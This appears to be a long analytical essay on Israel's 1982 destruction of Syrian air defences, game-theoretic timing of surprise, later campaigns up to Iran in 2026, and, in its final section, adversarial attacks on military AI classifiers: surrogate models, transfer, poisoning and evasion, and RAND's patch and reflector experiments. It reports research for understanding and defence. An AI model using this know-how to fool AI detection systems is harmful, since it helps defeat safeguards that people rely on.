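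A state can also reveal only part of a capability. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) suggests showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical data, which is roughly what Ivry says Israel did. Holmes adds that a weapon may perform badly if secrecy keeps its users from practising under realistic conditions. Israeli crews avoided this by rehearsing for years, partly against the real batteries, though each flight gave the Syrians a chance to notice something.

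### The cover story about the Hawkeye

Israel also tried to control what others learned about how the attack worked. Ivry admitted that Israel publicised the success of the E-2C Hawkeye radar aircraft as a cover story for "other air activity", but he did not say what that activity was. He said the air force later made every effort to sell the aircraft, which would be odd if it had been the reason Israel won.

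A false explanation of an attack can delay an opponent's response by diverting its limited money, engineers and time. An air force that believes a radar aircraft found its batteries will try to shoot that aircraft down, jam it or keep it at a distance. If drones found most of the batteries, this work leaves the real weakness in place, and crews will still switch on their radars for a decoy. The defender may not discover the mistake until the next attack, which is the first proper test of the new defence. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* gives the same effect as a reason to reveal capabilities on purpose, since a rival may spend heavily on countermeasures to a capability it only partly understands.

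The story could delay only the remedies that required Syria to know what had caused its losses. Syria could hide its batteries and keep its radars off without knowing whether drones or Hawkeyes had found them. It could also question its own crews, who had been shooting at the drones.

Some well-informed Americans accepted at least part of the story. Cordesman warned that Israel had conducted a "deliberate disinformation campaign" about its tactics and had obscured the existence of secret electronic equipment, but in the same article he credited the E-2Cs with helping to pinpoint the missile sites. The aircraft had suitable receivers, so he may have been right, but he may also have been repeating Israeli disinformation. A delegation from JINSA, an American group that promotes military ties with Israel, visited in October 1982 and heard much the same. Its newsletter reported that drones had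 made the batteries turn on their radars, "thus confirming their positions to the E-2Cs".

The story did not convince everyone. In April 1983, Clarke and his colleagues included the E-2C Hawkeye in their account of the air battle but not of the attack on the missiles. But Jewish Virtual Library's *IAF Aircraft Inventory* still calls the Hawkeyes the "linchpins" of the missile operation. Ivry says that some countries believed the story, but he does not name them, so we cannot tell whether it delayed Syria.

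Israel was also slow to tell the United States, its main ally, what it had learned, but it was probably bargaining more than hiding the information. *Israelis to Share Lessons of War With Pentagon* (Gwertzman, 1983) reported that the Americans had asked to discuss the results of the combat after the fighting ended in August 1982. Israel wanted a formal agreement that it would benefit from whatever the Americans worked out from the information. The US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, refused, and Israel dropped the demand only in March 1983. The two countries had shared such information after the wars of 1967 and 1973. Knowledge of how to beat Soviet weapons was valuable to the United States too, and Israel could still trade it after using it against Syria.

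### When it pays to wait

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats a new weapon as a resource for surprise, like a double agent or a cracked code. Using such a resource usually risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important.

Saving a resource can mean accepting a loss now. Axelrod mentions in a footnote the claim, disputed by two historians, that Britain let the Germans bomb Coventry in 1940 to avoid revealing that it was reading their messages.

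Axelrod illustrated the problem with a dice game. His figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop after any roll and collect $3 per point on that roll. After the cost of rolling, stopping at the first roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher earns $8.25, the best average result. Waiting for a six loses $3 on average, because it takes an average of six rolls, costing $21, to win $18.

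*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapted this idea to computer attacks, where the target can repair a weakness after an attack or happen to repair it before one. In its model, stealth (S) is the chance that a method will still work next year if its owner uses it now, and persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner waits. The owner knows today's stakes but only the likelihood of different stakes in future years, so the owner sets a threshold and uses the method whenever the stakes reach it.

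The value of having the method, V, is then

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

Here q is the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold, and G is the average stakes when they do. The discount factor w makes a gain next year worth less than the same gain now. The left part of the sum covers the years in which the owner uses the method, gains G and has a chance S of keeping it. The right part covers the years in which the owner waits, gains nothing and has a chance P of keeping it. Solving for V gives

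V = qG ÷ [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with w = 0.9. Let S be 0.1, so that the method is close to a one-time method. With a threshold of 4, the owner uses it in half of all years (q = 0.5) for an average gain of 5. If P is 0.9, V is 2.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 4.55. The same calculation for each threshold gives:

| Use the method when the stakes are | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.5 |
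|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 2 or more | 4.22 | **3.92** |
| 3 or more | 4.48 | 3.80 |
| 4 or more | **4.55** | 3.42 |
| 5 or more | 4.26 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 3.23 | 1.64 |

A method that is likely to last another year is worth saving for stakes of 4 or more. If it has only an even chance of lasting that long, its owner should use it for anything above the lowest stakes. The top row is the same in both columns because an owner who always uses the method never waits, so P makes no difference.

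Using the method lowers the chance of having it next year from P to S, which reduces expected future value by w(P − S)V. The thresholds arise because use is justified only when the stakes exceed this loss. With P at 0.9 and the best threshold, the loss is 0.72 × 4.55, or about 3.3, so stakes of 4 justify use but stakes of 3 do not. With P at 0.5, the loss is only about 1.4.

In this example, waiting too long loses more value than using the method too readily. With P at 0.9, an owner who always uses the method loses about 15 per cent of the best possible value, while one who holds out for a 6 loses 29 per cent. With P at 0.5, holding out for a 6 loses more than half. But waiting makes more sense if rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold with P at 0.9 rises to 16, a level the stakes reach in only a third of years.

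The pager attack shows what happens when P falls suddenly. According to Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024), three American officials said Israel acted because it feared Hezbollah might have discovered the operation, and one called it "a use it or lose it moment". Axelrod and Iliev explain the timing of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, in a similar way. It relied on four unknown software flaws, and fixing any of them might have stopped it working, so its designers had reason to hurry. They had also hidden it well enough to escape detection for 17 months, so they gave up less by using it.

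S is hard to estimate, because an opponent who knows the remedy may not apply it. Axelrod and Iliev criticise China for halting rare-earth exports in 2010 to make Japan release a fishing captain. They argue that China wasted its near-monopoly on a minor dispute, because other countries then invested in their own supplies and China could not use the same pressure again. But when China restricted exports again in 2025, after other countries had had fifteen years to fix the problem, some car factories abroad soon ran short of magnets. Axelrod and Iliev also cite a finding that about 30 per cent of disclosed software flaws remained unpatched after a month.

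### The choice in June 1982

Ivry's critic compared using the method in Lebanon with saving it for a general war with Syria, so the model needs to include only one future event. Assuming a 5 per cent chance of a general war each year, with w still at 0.9 and S still at 0.1, a P of 0.9 means Israel should have used the method in Lebanon if it was worth at least 16 per cent as much there as in a general war. If P was 0.5, the threshold was 3 per cent. The critic was therefore right only if the method was likely to stay usable while saved, using it did ruin it, and it was worth many times more in a general war than in Lebanon.

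The method might have become less effective if Israel had saved it. It depended on recordings of particular Soviet radars, and the Soviet Union was already fielding newer ones. Cordesman pointed to the SA-8, which could take information from distant radars and so needed to transmit only briefly when it fired. Syria might have acquired enough of these weapons to weaken the method without ever seeing it used. However, JINSA's newsletter reported that Israel attacked SA-8s in Lebanon with identical tactics, which suggests that the air force did not think the new missile made its method useless.

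An S of 0.1 was probably too pessimistic, at least in the short term. Israel destroyed replacement batteries on 10 June and successfully attacked new ones in early July. Cordesman concluded that the Soviet Union either had no remedy or would not supply one. This evidence covers only about a month rather than a year, and Syria did later change its defences. But if S was 0.5, the figure of 16 per cent falls to about 9 per cent. A successful cover story would have a similar effect, because a method works for longer if the opponent learns the wrong lesson from its use.

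The model also treats the method as surviving or failing as a whole. The Israeli method had many parts, so Syria could learn to distrust decoys and still be vulnerable to jamming. An exposed method might still work, but more slowly and with some losses, as it did against the batteries that Syria hid in villages.

The model also does not allow for a method that improves while its owner waits. The Israeli air force spent nine years practising, and an attack in 1976 would have been much weaker. Even the final one-day postponement helped, because it showed Israel where Syria moved its batteries. That information could go out of date sooner than any other part of the plan, since Syria could have moved the batteries again within hours. By the morning of 9 June, Israel had much less to gain from waiting another day.

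A further assumption is that the stakes do not depend on what the owner does. Israel partly set its own stakes, because the batteries became urgent only when Sharon's advance brought the army near them. The attack could also have changed the stakes by starting the general war for which the critic wanted to save the method. Israel would then have used the method at the start of that war, arguably when it would have been most useful.

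Deterrence breaks the same assumption, and Axelrod and Iliev leave it for future work. Axelrod had come close to the subject in 1979, when he noted that a country expecting a long peace might use up a resource to influence its rival's defence spending and forces. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general war would bring Israel losses of 100, and that the method would reduce them to 80 if it still worked. By the earlier calculation, with P at 0.9 and S at 0.1, saving the method was worth about 3. If the attack lowered the annual chance of war from 5 to 4 per cent for ten years, it reduced Israel's expected losses by about 6 after discounting. Ivry's reply could therefore be right even if deterrence was weak. But if defeat made Syria more eager to fight and raised the chance to 6 per cent, the attack increased Israel's expected losses by about 6, in addition to the loss of the method.

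Axelrod and Iliev also use the model to warn defenders that if attackers save their best methods for high stakes, what happens when the stakes are low is a poor guide to one's own vulnerability. Syrian crews had watched Israeli drones fly over the Bekaa for thirteen months without an attack on their batteries. They could easily have taken this as a sign that the missiles were working.

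## How long the advantage lasted

Ivry's critic feared that Syria would learn from its defeat, and Syria had good reason to. It could make the Israeli attack harder to repeat, for example by letting crews fire without revealing their positions, or it could leave Israel its advantage in the air and pursue its own aims by other means, such as rockets or Lebanese politics. Only the first kind of response would end the countermeasure round, but a government that can achieve its aims another way may not mind leaving the round open.

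### Syria's missiles in Lebanon after June

Syria kept sending missiles into Lebanon through the summer, and Israel kept destroying them. The batteries that hid in villages did best. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the shooting down of the Israeli Phantom an ambush, in which a crew usually stays silent until an aircraft is well within range. *Soviet Military Review* had recommended ambushes among other methods in 1981, so Syria had found at least a partial answer, helped by the fact that Israel was not attacking across the Syrian border. Syria's losses were still heavy, but losing about three batteries for one Phantom was a better exchange for Syria than the result of 9 June.

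In September Syria tried a weapon that needed no guidance radar. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israeli Planes Destroy Four Syrian Sam Missiles in Lebanon* (1982) reported an air strike on a vehicle carrying four SA-9s, short-range missiles with infrared sensors, beside the Beirut–Damascus highway near the ceasefire line. The agency also reported that Israeli aircraft destroyed a second launcher at the same spot the next day. A senior officer had recently told reporters that there were no Syrian missiles in Lebanon, so the first launcher had probably just arrived.

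Decoys with enlarged radar echoes could not have provoked an SA-9, and the missile emitted no guidance signal for an anti-radiation missile to follow. Israel must have found the launchers some other way, perhaps with drones or with observers near the line. Its reconnaissance therefore still worked when its decoys and anti-radiation missiles were of no use. The SA-9 could reach only a few kilometres, so Syria had given up most of its air defences' range by using a missile that emitted no guidance signal.

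### What the Soviet Union sent

By the spring of 1984 the Soviet Union had replaced all the aircraft that Syria lost in Lebanon. The CIA's memorandum of that May also lists at least two squadrons of newer MiG-23 fighters, new radars, and an automated command system called Vektor 2 that linked Syria's air defences. Syrian controllers had known very little about what was happening over Lebanon, and Vektor 2 addressed that weakness. But it could only pass on what its radars detected, and an SA-6 crew still had to transmit to fire. The CIA saw few signs that Syria had adopted new tactics, and it expected Israel's lead to grow over the next five years.

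The most conspicuous delivery was the SA-5 missile, which no country outside the Warsaw Pact had received before. Its range of about 150 miles was enough to cover Lebanon and northern Israel. *As Israel and the Arabs Battle, Moscow Collects the Dividends* (Phillips, 1983) describes two Soviet-crewed sites, near Damascus and Homs, with at least 20 missiles each.

Soviet designers had built the SA-5 in the early 1960s to hit high-flying bombers, and Phillips thought that low-flying Israeli fighters would be fairly safe from it. One reason is that the curve of the earth hides low aircraft from distant radars. Over flat ground, a radar ten metres up can detect an aircraft flying at 100 metres only out to about 54 kilometres, but it can detect one at 7,500 metres out to about 370 kilometres, farther than the missile could fly. The SA-5 mainly threatened large aircraft that fly high and stay in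 one area, and Phillips was particularly worried about the E-2C Hawkeye.

The Soviet decision to send the SA-5 is poor evidence that Israel's cover story about the Hawkeye fooled anyone. The missile was a sensible choice whether or not Soviet planners believed the story, because it threatened any large jamming aircraft, including Israel's Boeing 707. The SA-5 might have forced Israel to keep these aircraft farther back, which would have weakened a repeat of the 1982 attack, but it would not have given SA-6 crews a safer way to use their radar.

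The Soviet crews probably protected Syria more than the missiles did, since Israel could not bomb an SA-5 site without killing Soviet soldiers. Phillips, in an essay on Soviet gains for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, feared that a clash between Israeli and Soviet forces would draw in the United States. He also thought that the missiles made Syria bolder in Lebanon. The CIA was less alarmed. It considered the SA-5 of "marginal value" to Syria's forces, and thought that Moscow was mainly repairing its relations with Damascus and showing that it would defend Syria. Its judgement of the weapon held up for a long time. A Syrian SA-5 did not bring down an Israeli F-16 until February 2018.

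### Rockets and Lebanese politics

The Soviet Union also sent at least nine launchers for the SS-21, a ballistic missile with a range of about 70 kilometres. Syria could fire it at an air base, a fuel depot or a town without having to locate fighters in the air or overcome jamming.

Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Syria's defence minister concluded from the Bekaa that the next war would be a "surface-to-surface war". Ivry said Syria and Iraq then started to buy Scuds, which are Soviet surface-to-surface missiles, but both countries had already bought some in the 1970s. The defeat probably strengthened a policy that Syria already had. More Scuds gave Syria a way to hurt Israel without first winning in the air, though they would not have saved any of the air-defence batteries in the Bekaa.

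Syria's position in Lebanon also recovered quickly. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that, three months after the battle, the commander of Israel's northern front told reporters Syria had three divisions and 1,200 tanks there. In May 1983 Israel and Lebanon signed an agreement on the withdrawal of foreign troops. Syria refused to leave, and Phillips wrote that September that it had blocked the agreement. Lebanon cancelled the agreement in March 1984. The CIA's memorandum, written soon afterwards, describes a stronger Syrian position in Lebanon and a disintegrating Lebanese government. Syrian troops stayed until 2005.

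Destroying Syria's air defences could not make a Lebanese government strong enough to keep a treaty with Israel. The CIA traces Israel's troubles to the siege of Beirut, the guerrilla war in the south, and a mission that the Israeli government never clearly defined once its troops had gone more than 43 kilometres into Lebanon. The success in the Bekaa may have contributed to these troubles, because it made the advance on Beirut safer and so helped Israel into a position from which it could not easily withdraw.

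### Four later attacks on air defences

The US Navy bombed Syrian positions in Lebanon on 4 December 1983, a day after Syrian crews had fired at American reconnaissance aircraft. Senior commanders set the strike for earlier in the day than the carriers had planned, and some aircraft took off without a full load of bombs. Syria shot down two of the 28 aircraft, or 7 per cent. But the Syrians relied largely on guns and heat-seeking missiles. Decoys and anti-radiation missiles would have done little against these, so the strike is weak evidence about whether Israel's method still worked.

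Iraq in 1991 was a much better test. On the first night, American forces sent decoy drones towards Baghdad, and navy aircraft released gliding decoys derived from the Israeli Samson. Iraqi crews switched on their radars, and American aircraft fired anti-radiation missiles at them. Within days most crews had stopped using their guidance radars and were firing missiles unguided, as some Syrian crews had done in 1982. The coalition flew about 100,000 sorties and lost about 40 aircraft in combat, a rate of 0.04 per cent. Many of those sorties never came near a missile, but even a rate ten times higher would be far below Israel's loss rate of 4 per cent in the first days of the 1973 war.

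By the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqis and the Soviet officers whose weapons they used had had nearly nine years to study the Bekaa. Lambeth (1992), in *Desert Storm and Its Meaning*, calls the air campaign close to a laboratory test of American attack against Soviet-style air defences. He reports that Russian analysts afterwards acknowledged serious weaknesses in the Soviet reliance on overlapping, redundant defences. He also suspects that they had privately given up on directing fighters almost entirely from the ground, which had already failed the Syrians. Soviet officials had insisted that Iraq was not following their practice, much as they had blamed Syria's crews. The Soviet Union collapsed within the year, so even those who understood the attack had no money or government left to answer it.

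The Americans had less success at low altitude. Roza (2026), in *What the Iran war is teaching the US about air superiority*, cites an official finding that two-thirds of the US Air Force aircraft shot down in 1991 were below 12,000 feet. At that height they were within reach of guns and heat-seeking missiles, which emit no radar signal to warn the pilot. Iraq also fired about 40 Scuds at Israel, and the coalition could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. Ivry said Syria's defence minister had expected this kind of surface-to-surface war.

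When NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999, Serbian crews countered attacks on their radars more directly, by moving their batteries often and transmitting rarely. The battery that shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft reportedly limited its radar to about 20 seconds at a time. An anti-radiation missile flying at 700 metres a second needs 57 seconds to cover 40 kilometres. If the crew switches the radar off after 20 seconds, the missile has no signal to follow for the last 37 seconds and must steer towards the radar's last recorded position.

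Most of Serbia's mobile SA-6 batteries survived the war by limiting their use of radar, and NATO had to keep sending jammers and radar-hunting aircraft along with its bombers. But batteries with their radars off rarely shot anything down, and they failed to protect what they were supposed to defend. NATO lost two aircraft in about 38,000 sorties and kept bombing until Serbia withdrew from Kosovo.

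The same tactics can work better for a defender if the attacker is slow. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* compares Israel's attack on Iran in 2025 with Russia's on Ukraine in 2022. Russia struck more than three-quarters of Ukraine's air defence sites in the first few days, but Ukraine had moved its mobile systems hours earlier and saved about 90 per cent of them. Russian planners drew up targets only once every 24 hours and seem to have assumed that every strike had worked, whereas Ivry had demanded two confirmations for each battery. By the ninth day Ukraine had partly rebuilt its network. CSIS doubts that launchers operating alone would have done as well against the large, mixed formations that Israel uses, so Russian mistakes may explain much of Ukraine's success.

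Azerbaijan also used decoys in its 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. It reportedly converted An-2s, slow Soviet biplanes designed in the 1940s, to fly without crews towards Armenian positions. When the Armenians fired at them, Azerbaijani drones could locate the source. An An-2 could never pass for a fighter, but it has the radar echo of a real aircraft, and an air-defence crew cannot be sure that it carries no bombs. FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) notes that Azerbaijan's drones found and destroyed even S-300s, a much more modern Russian system than the SA-6. It describes the famous videos of these strikes as more revealing than new, since Israel had used drones to find missile sites decades earlier.

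Nobody has established how many Armenian systems the biplanes exposed, and the drones might have found most of them without help. Even so, the trick was still worth trying 38 years after the Bekaa. Armenian officers could have read about the Syrian defeat, but their crews would still have faced the same choice as the Syrians whenever something appeared on the screen.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel gained control of the air over western Iran within four days in June 2025 and lost no crewed aircraft. It had prepared for even longer than the nine years it spent preparing for the Bekaa attack. According to CSIS, Israeli crews had trained since 2007 against the S-300, Iran's most effective air defence system. Army Technology's *Why has Iran’s air defence network failed so badly* adds that Israel studied the system in 2015 during exercises with Greece, which had an earlier version. In November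 2024, intelligence and air force officers began compiling a joint list of targets, which they watched until the attack.

The opening attack differed from the one in 1982. Israeli agents had smuggled drones and missiles into Iran and launched them at air defence sites from close by. Long-range batteries are built to stop aircraft many kilometres away and are almost helpless against small drones launched nearby. Israel also killed senior commanders and fired ballistic missiles from aircraft hundreds of kilometres away. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *The Evolution of Iran’s Asymmetric Air Defence Strategy* cites an Israeli estimate that more than a hundred systems were hit in 12 days. One Israeli navigator claimed that Iran fired no surface-to-air missiles. If that is close to true, Israel had little need for decoys to make the crews turn on their radars.

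CSIS points out that Israel would have to rebuild its secret networks before it could attack in this way again, while other countries could copy the idea. Smuggling in drones was therefore close to a one-time method for Israel, but it could more easily reuse what it learned from years of training against the S-300.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. USI of India's *Joint Air Campaigns* describes an early strike by roughly 200 aircraft, aimed mainly at air defences. Fighting slowed with a ceasefire in April. Some strikes resumed within weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), and the situation was still unsettled in October.

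American drones again found batteries and kept them in view for other attackers to strike. FPRI reviewed more than 35 videos released by the US military and found that drones had helped to destroy at least three radars. One was a derivative of Spoon Rest, the search radar of the SA-2. Another video shows the destruction of a launcher for an Iranian copy of the SA-6. The military chose which videos to release, so they don't show how often such attacks failed. But they show that equipment derived from the types Syria used in 1982 was still vulnerable to a drone and a guided bomb.

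Iran nevertheless did better than in 2025. By September, according to Roza, it had shot down an F-15E fighter, an A-10 attack aircraft and 45 MQ-9 drones. In April FPRI had cited a report of up to 11 drones lost, at least one of them in its hangar. The increase may be due as much to five more months of war as to better shooting. The MQ-9 is large and slow. In this war it did much of what the Scout and Mastiff had done over the Bekaa, so by shooting it down Iran was attacking the drones used to find its air-defence batteries.

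The larger totals in the news are a poor measure of how well Iran's air defences worked. *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (Scanlon, 2026) reports 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by October, but that number includes aircraft hit on the ground. A May list by the Congressional Research Service (2026) included four F-15Es shot down, one by Iran and three by friendly fire over Kuwait.

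The Al Jazeera study attributes Iran's improvement partly to sensors that do not transmit. Iran has reportedly spread ordinary cameras and heat sensors over a wide area and connected them to data centres, where AI software detects and identifies aircraft. Anti-radiation missiles cannot home in on these sensors, and radar jamming does not affect them. To shoot aircraft down, Iran has turned to shoulder-fired missiles and small "loitering" missiles, which circle until a target appears and can cost less than $100,000.

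The evidence for this network is thin. Much of it comes from an Israeli news report, and the study acknowledges that nobody outside Iran knows how large the network is. Cameras have a shorter range than radar, and cloud can block their view. TWZ's *Did sensors on Iranian drones help shoot down F-15E* discusses unconfirmed reports that Iran also used sensors on drones. In Press TV's *Iran rejects US strategy of prolonged confrontation* (2026), a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards says that Iran has built at least three new air defence systems and fixed its earlier shortcomings, but he would have reason to say this even if it were false. Antonio Giustozzi of RUSI, a British defence institute, describes more uneven progress, in which Iran's forces have "adapted, struggled and adapted again" since June 2025.

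Iran also moved much of the contest to the ground. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) describes attacks on radars, satellite communications and aircraft at American bases in five countries. *Iran's Asymmetric Counterair Campaign* (Bremer and Grieco, 2026) reports that on 27 March drones and missiles destroyed an E-3 Sentry, a large radar aircraft, on the ground at its base in Saudi Arabia. In 1983, by contrast, Phillips had worried that Syria's SA-5s would shoot down Israel's smaller radar aircraft in flight.

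### Whether the method expired

| Attack | Decoy aircraft | Attacker's preparation | Defenders' behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bekaa, June 1982 | Many | Nine years | Fixed sites, radars on | 19 batteries silenced, no aircraft lost |
| Lebanon, December 1983 | None known | Hurried | Guns and heat-seeking missiles | 2 of 28 aircraft lost |
| Iraq, 1991 | Many on the first night | Over five months | Radars on, then mostly silent | Control above 12,000 feet, about 40 aircraft lost |
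| Serbia, 1999 | Little part | Months | Frequent moves, brief transmissions | Most SA-6 batteries survived, 2 aircraft lost |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Old biplanes | Unclear | Fired at decoys, sites visible to drones | Many systems destroyed |
| Iran, June 2025 | Not reported | Training since 2007 | Taken by surprise | Over 100 systems hit, no crewed aircraft lost |
| Iran, 2026 | Not reported | Built on 2025 | Dispersal, passive sensors, attacks on bases | Many systems destroyed, 2 crewed aircraft and dozens of drones shot down |

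The method worked very well again in the attack on Iraq, which used a decoy closely related to the Israeli one against the same family of Soviet missiles. More specific advantages did go out of date, such as recordings of particular radars, knowledge of where batteries were and the surprise of the first afternoon. An air force that kept renewing these could use the general method for decades.

The method worked less well against defenders who had adapted. Syria's hidden batteries took longer to destroy, and Serbia kept most of its mobile ones for 78 days. In both cases the defenders had to fire less to survive. Attackers who only wanted to fly and bomb could accept the surviving batteries, but these would have been a serious problem for an attacker who needed every battery destroyed by a certain hour.

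Preparation fits the results in the table better than decoys do, since Israel succeeded in 2025 with no reported decoys and the hurried attack of 1983 lost by far the largest share of its aircraft. However, the table probably overstates the attackers' advantage, because Iraq, Serbia, Armenia and Iran were all weaker than the countries or alliances that attacked them, and governments tend to attack when they expect to win. None of these cases shows how the method would work against an equally strong defender that had prepared for as long as the attacker.

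If Iran's cameras work as described, a crew using them can transmit nothing and still track an aircraft and fire a heat-seeking missile at it. Sending a decoy to provoke such a crew would give the attacker no radar signal to record, although the launch might still reveal the crew's position. The attacker would have to find the cameras, cut their links to the data centres, or learn what makes the software mistake one object for another.

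## What an attacker would have to learn about a military AI system

The cameras that Iran has reportedly connected to data centres depend on a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories such as "drone", "fighter" or "bird". Developers give it many labelled examples rather than writing out its rules, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The resulting classifier can be accurate and still make mistakes that no person would make.

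An adversarial attack is an input or training example designed to cause an AI system to make a mistake. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks by when they happen. A poisoning attack changes the data from which a system learns. An evasion attack changes what the finished system receives, for example through a printed pattern on a vehicle. Israel's 1982 attack was closer to evasion, because Israel could change what Syrian radars received but not how Soviet engineers had designed them.

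### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An attacker will rarely have the enemy's classifier to practise on, but it can build a surrogate model that imitates the classifier and test attacks on that. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article for NATO's air power centre, Alhajjar (2022) explains that an input designed to confuse one model can have a similar effect on another. Researchers call this transfer.

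Transfer happens largely because models that learn the same task from similar pictures come to rely on similar patterns. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from 1,000 pixels, and making any pixel slightly lighter or darker raises or lowers the total by 0.01. An attacker who knows the right change for every pixel can move the total by 10. An attacker who guesses will get about half of them wrong, and the changes will roughly cancel out. With a surrogate that gives the right change for 750 pixels and the wrong one for 250, the attacker can still move the total by 5. Real classifiers are far more complicated, but this is roughly why an imperfect copy can be useful when random noise is not.

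An attacker's copy of a target model gets worse as its training data differ more from the target's. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) note in *SAIPAS*, a study of attacks on radar images, that such differences may make attacks developed on the copy less effective against the target. They also note that many operational radar datasets are confidential, so differences in data are likely to be a bigger obstacle to attacking military systems than commercial ones.

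### Probing a radar and probing a model

Israel's electronic intelligence effort against the missile batteries can be reduced to four steps, each with a rough equivalent for a classifier:

| Step | Syrian battery | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Provoke | Fly a drone towards it | Present an altered object to its sensor |
| Observe | Record the radar's signals | Watch for any visible reaction |
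| Model | Build a copy, partly from captured parts | Train a surrogate on similar data |
| Rehearse | Fly against the copy | Test alterations on the surrogate |

The last two steps apply well to attacks on military AI. Rehearsal may be easier, since a computer can test thousands of alterations overnight, while Israel needed a transport aircraft full of cadets to test its chaff. In a 2020 article for The Forge, an Australian military education site, Jacob Simpson proposed testing deceptive tactics on a simulation of the enemy's intelligence system. He added that someone would first have to learn enough about how the enemy had built that system.

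The comparison is weakest at the second step. A radar had to transmit, but a classifier connected to a camera may emit nothing. Attackers can copy some commercial models by sending them many inputs and studying the answers, which NIST calls model extraction, but a military system is unlikely to accept inputs from the enemy. The attacker sees only what happens afterwards, such as a vehicle stopping or a missile launching. A lack of response is ambiguous, much as a Syrian radar's silence was, because the software may have missed the object or an officer may have seen the alert and ignored it.

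An attacker would also learn little from each visible reaction. Suppose a system reacts to 90 per cent of ordinary drones and 70 per cent of disguised ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, an attacker would need about 60 flights with the disguise and 60 without. By contrast, an attacker could learn a radar's frequency from a single intercepted transmission.

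Capturing the system would avoid this problem. In *Adversarial AI Concerns in Air Warfare Platforms* (2025), Singh, a retired Indian air marshal, points out that drones and aircraft increasingly carry their models on board, so an enemy who recovers a wreck might recover the model too. Parts from a captured SA-3 helped Israel build a copy, but someone who extracted a working model could run the original as often as they liked. Singh also warns that several military systems may share one expensive dataset, so a single theft could expose them all, and that an enemy looking for such data might not set off any alarm. Much of this comes from a 2019 paper by Marcus Comiter, and these are possibilities rather than known cases.

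### What knowledge was worth in RAND's experiment

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge and whether attacks work outdoors. In their scenario, American forces use AI to search camera images, radar images and intercepted communications for a valuable asset that the enemy is trying to hide.

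For the first experiment they trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. It labelled 73 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. They then attacked it with different amounts of knowledge, using a surrogate in every case except the first:

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the internal numbers | 8% |
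| The design and the training data | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

The attacker who knew neither the design nor the data still cut accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with 65 for an attacker with full knowledge. When the researchers blurred the less informed attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20 per cent. Random guessing among the ten categories would score 10 per cent.

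These numbers suggest little benefit from spying on the enemy's model, but they probably understate it. In the experiment, the attacker could alter every pixel of the image digitally, which nobody can do to a camera in the field without breaking into its network. The researchers also suspected that the surrogate closely resembled the target because the photographs in CIFAR-10 were so alike. A surrogate trained on public photographs would probably resemble a classifier of secret infrared images much less.

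They tried two defences. The first was to divide the training data among three models and keep two in reserve in case the enemy stole the other. Each model had less data to learn from and scored only 10 to 12 per cent under the same attack by someone with no inside knowledge, which was worse than the original. The second was to scramble the pixels in a way that the attacker could not easily copy. This made attacks much less effective but lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 per cent even when no one was attacking.

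### The Jeep, the reflectors and the radio

To test attacks outdoors, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote property with buildings, dense vegetation and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and placed others along its route, then tested whether three models could find the Jeep in the video. They had designed the patches with complete knowledge of all three models.

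Detection fell almost to zero when the researchers added patches digitally to test images. The printed patches confused the models at low heights, sometimes making one Jeep look like two objects, but they stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Surveillance aircraft take images from much farther away, and the researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at that distance. A patch that size might be used to hide a building, but not a moving vehicle.

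They also argued that a patch would fail too often against video. At 30 frames a second, a patch that worked in 99 per cent of frames would still reveal the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. They note that this assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene from nearly the same angle, so the failures would probably come in bunches with longer gaps between them. The argument from distance is stronger, though it is less reassuring about small attack drones, which spend the end of their flight well below 100 feet.

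The radar experiment was a simulation. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a flight path into a detailed image, and it works at night. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find and identify military vehicles in such images, then added the simulated echo of a foot-wide metal reflector to each vehicle. The model's score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors in random places had no effect. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, its score rose to 56. Reflectors also appear as bright spots, so they might draw attention to the vehicles the enemy wants to hide.

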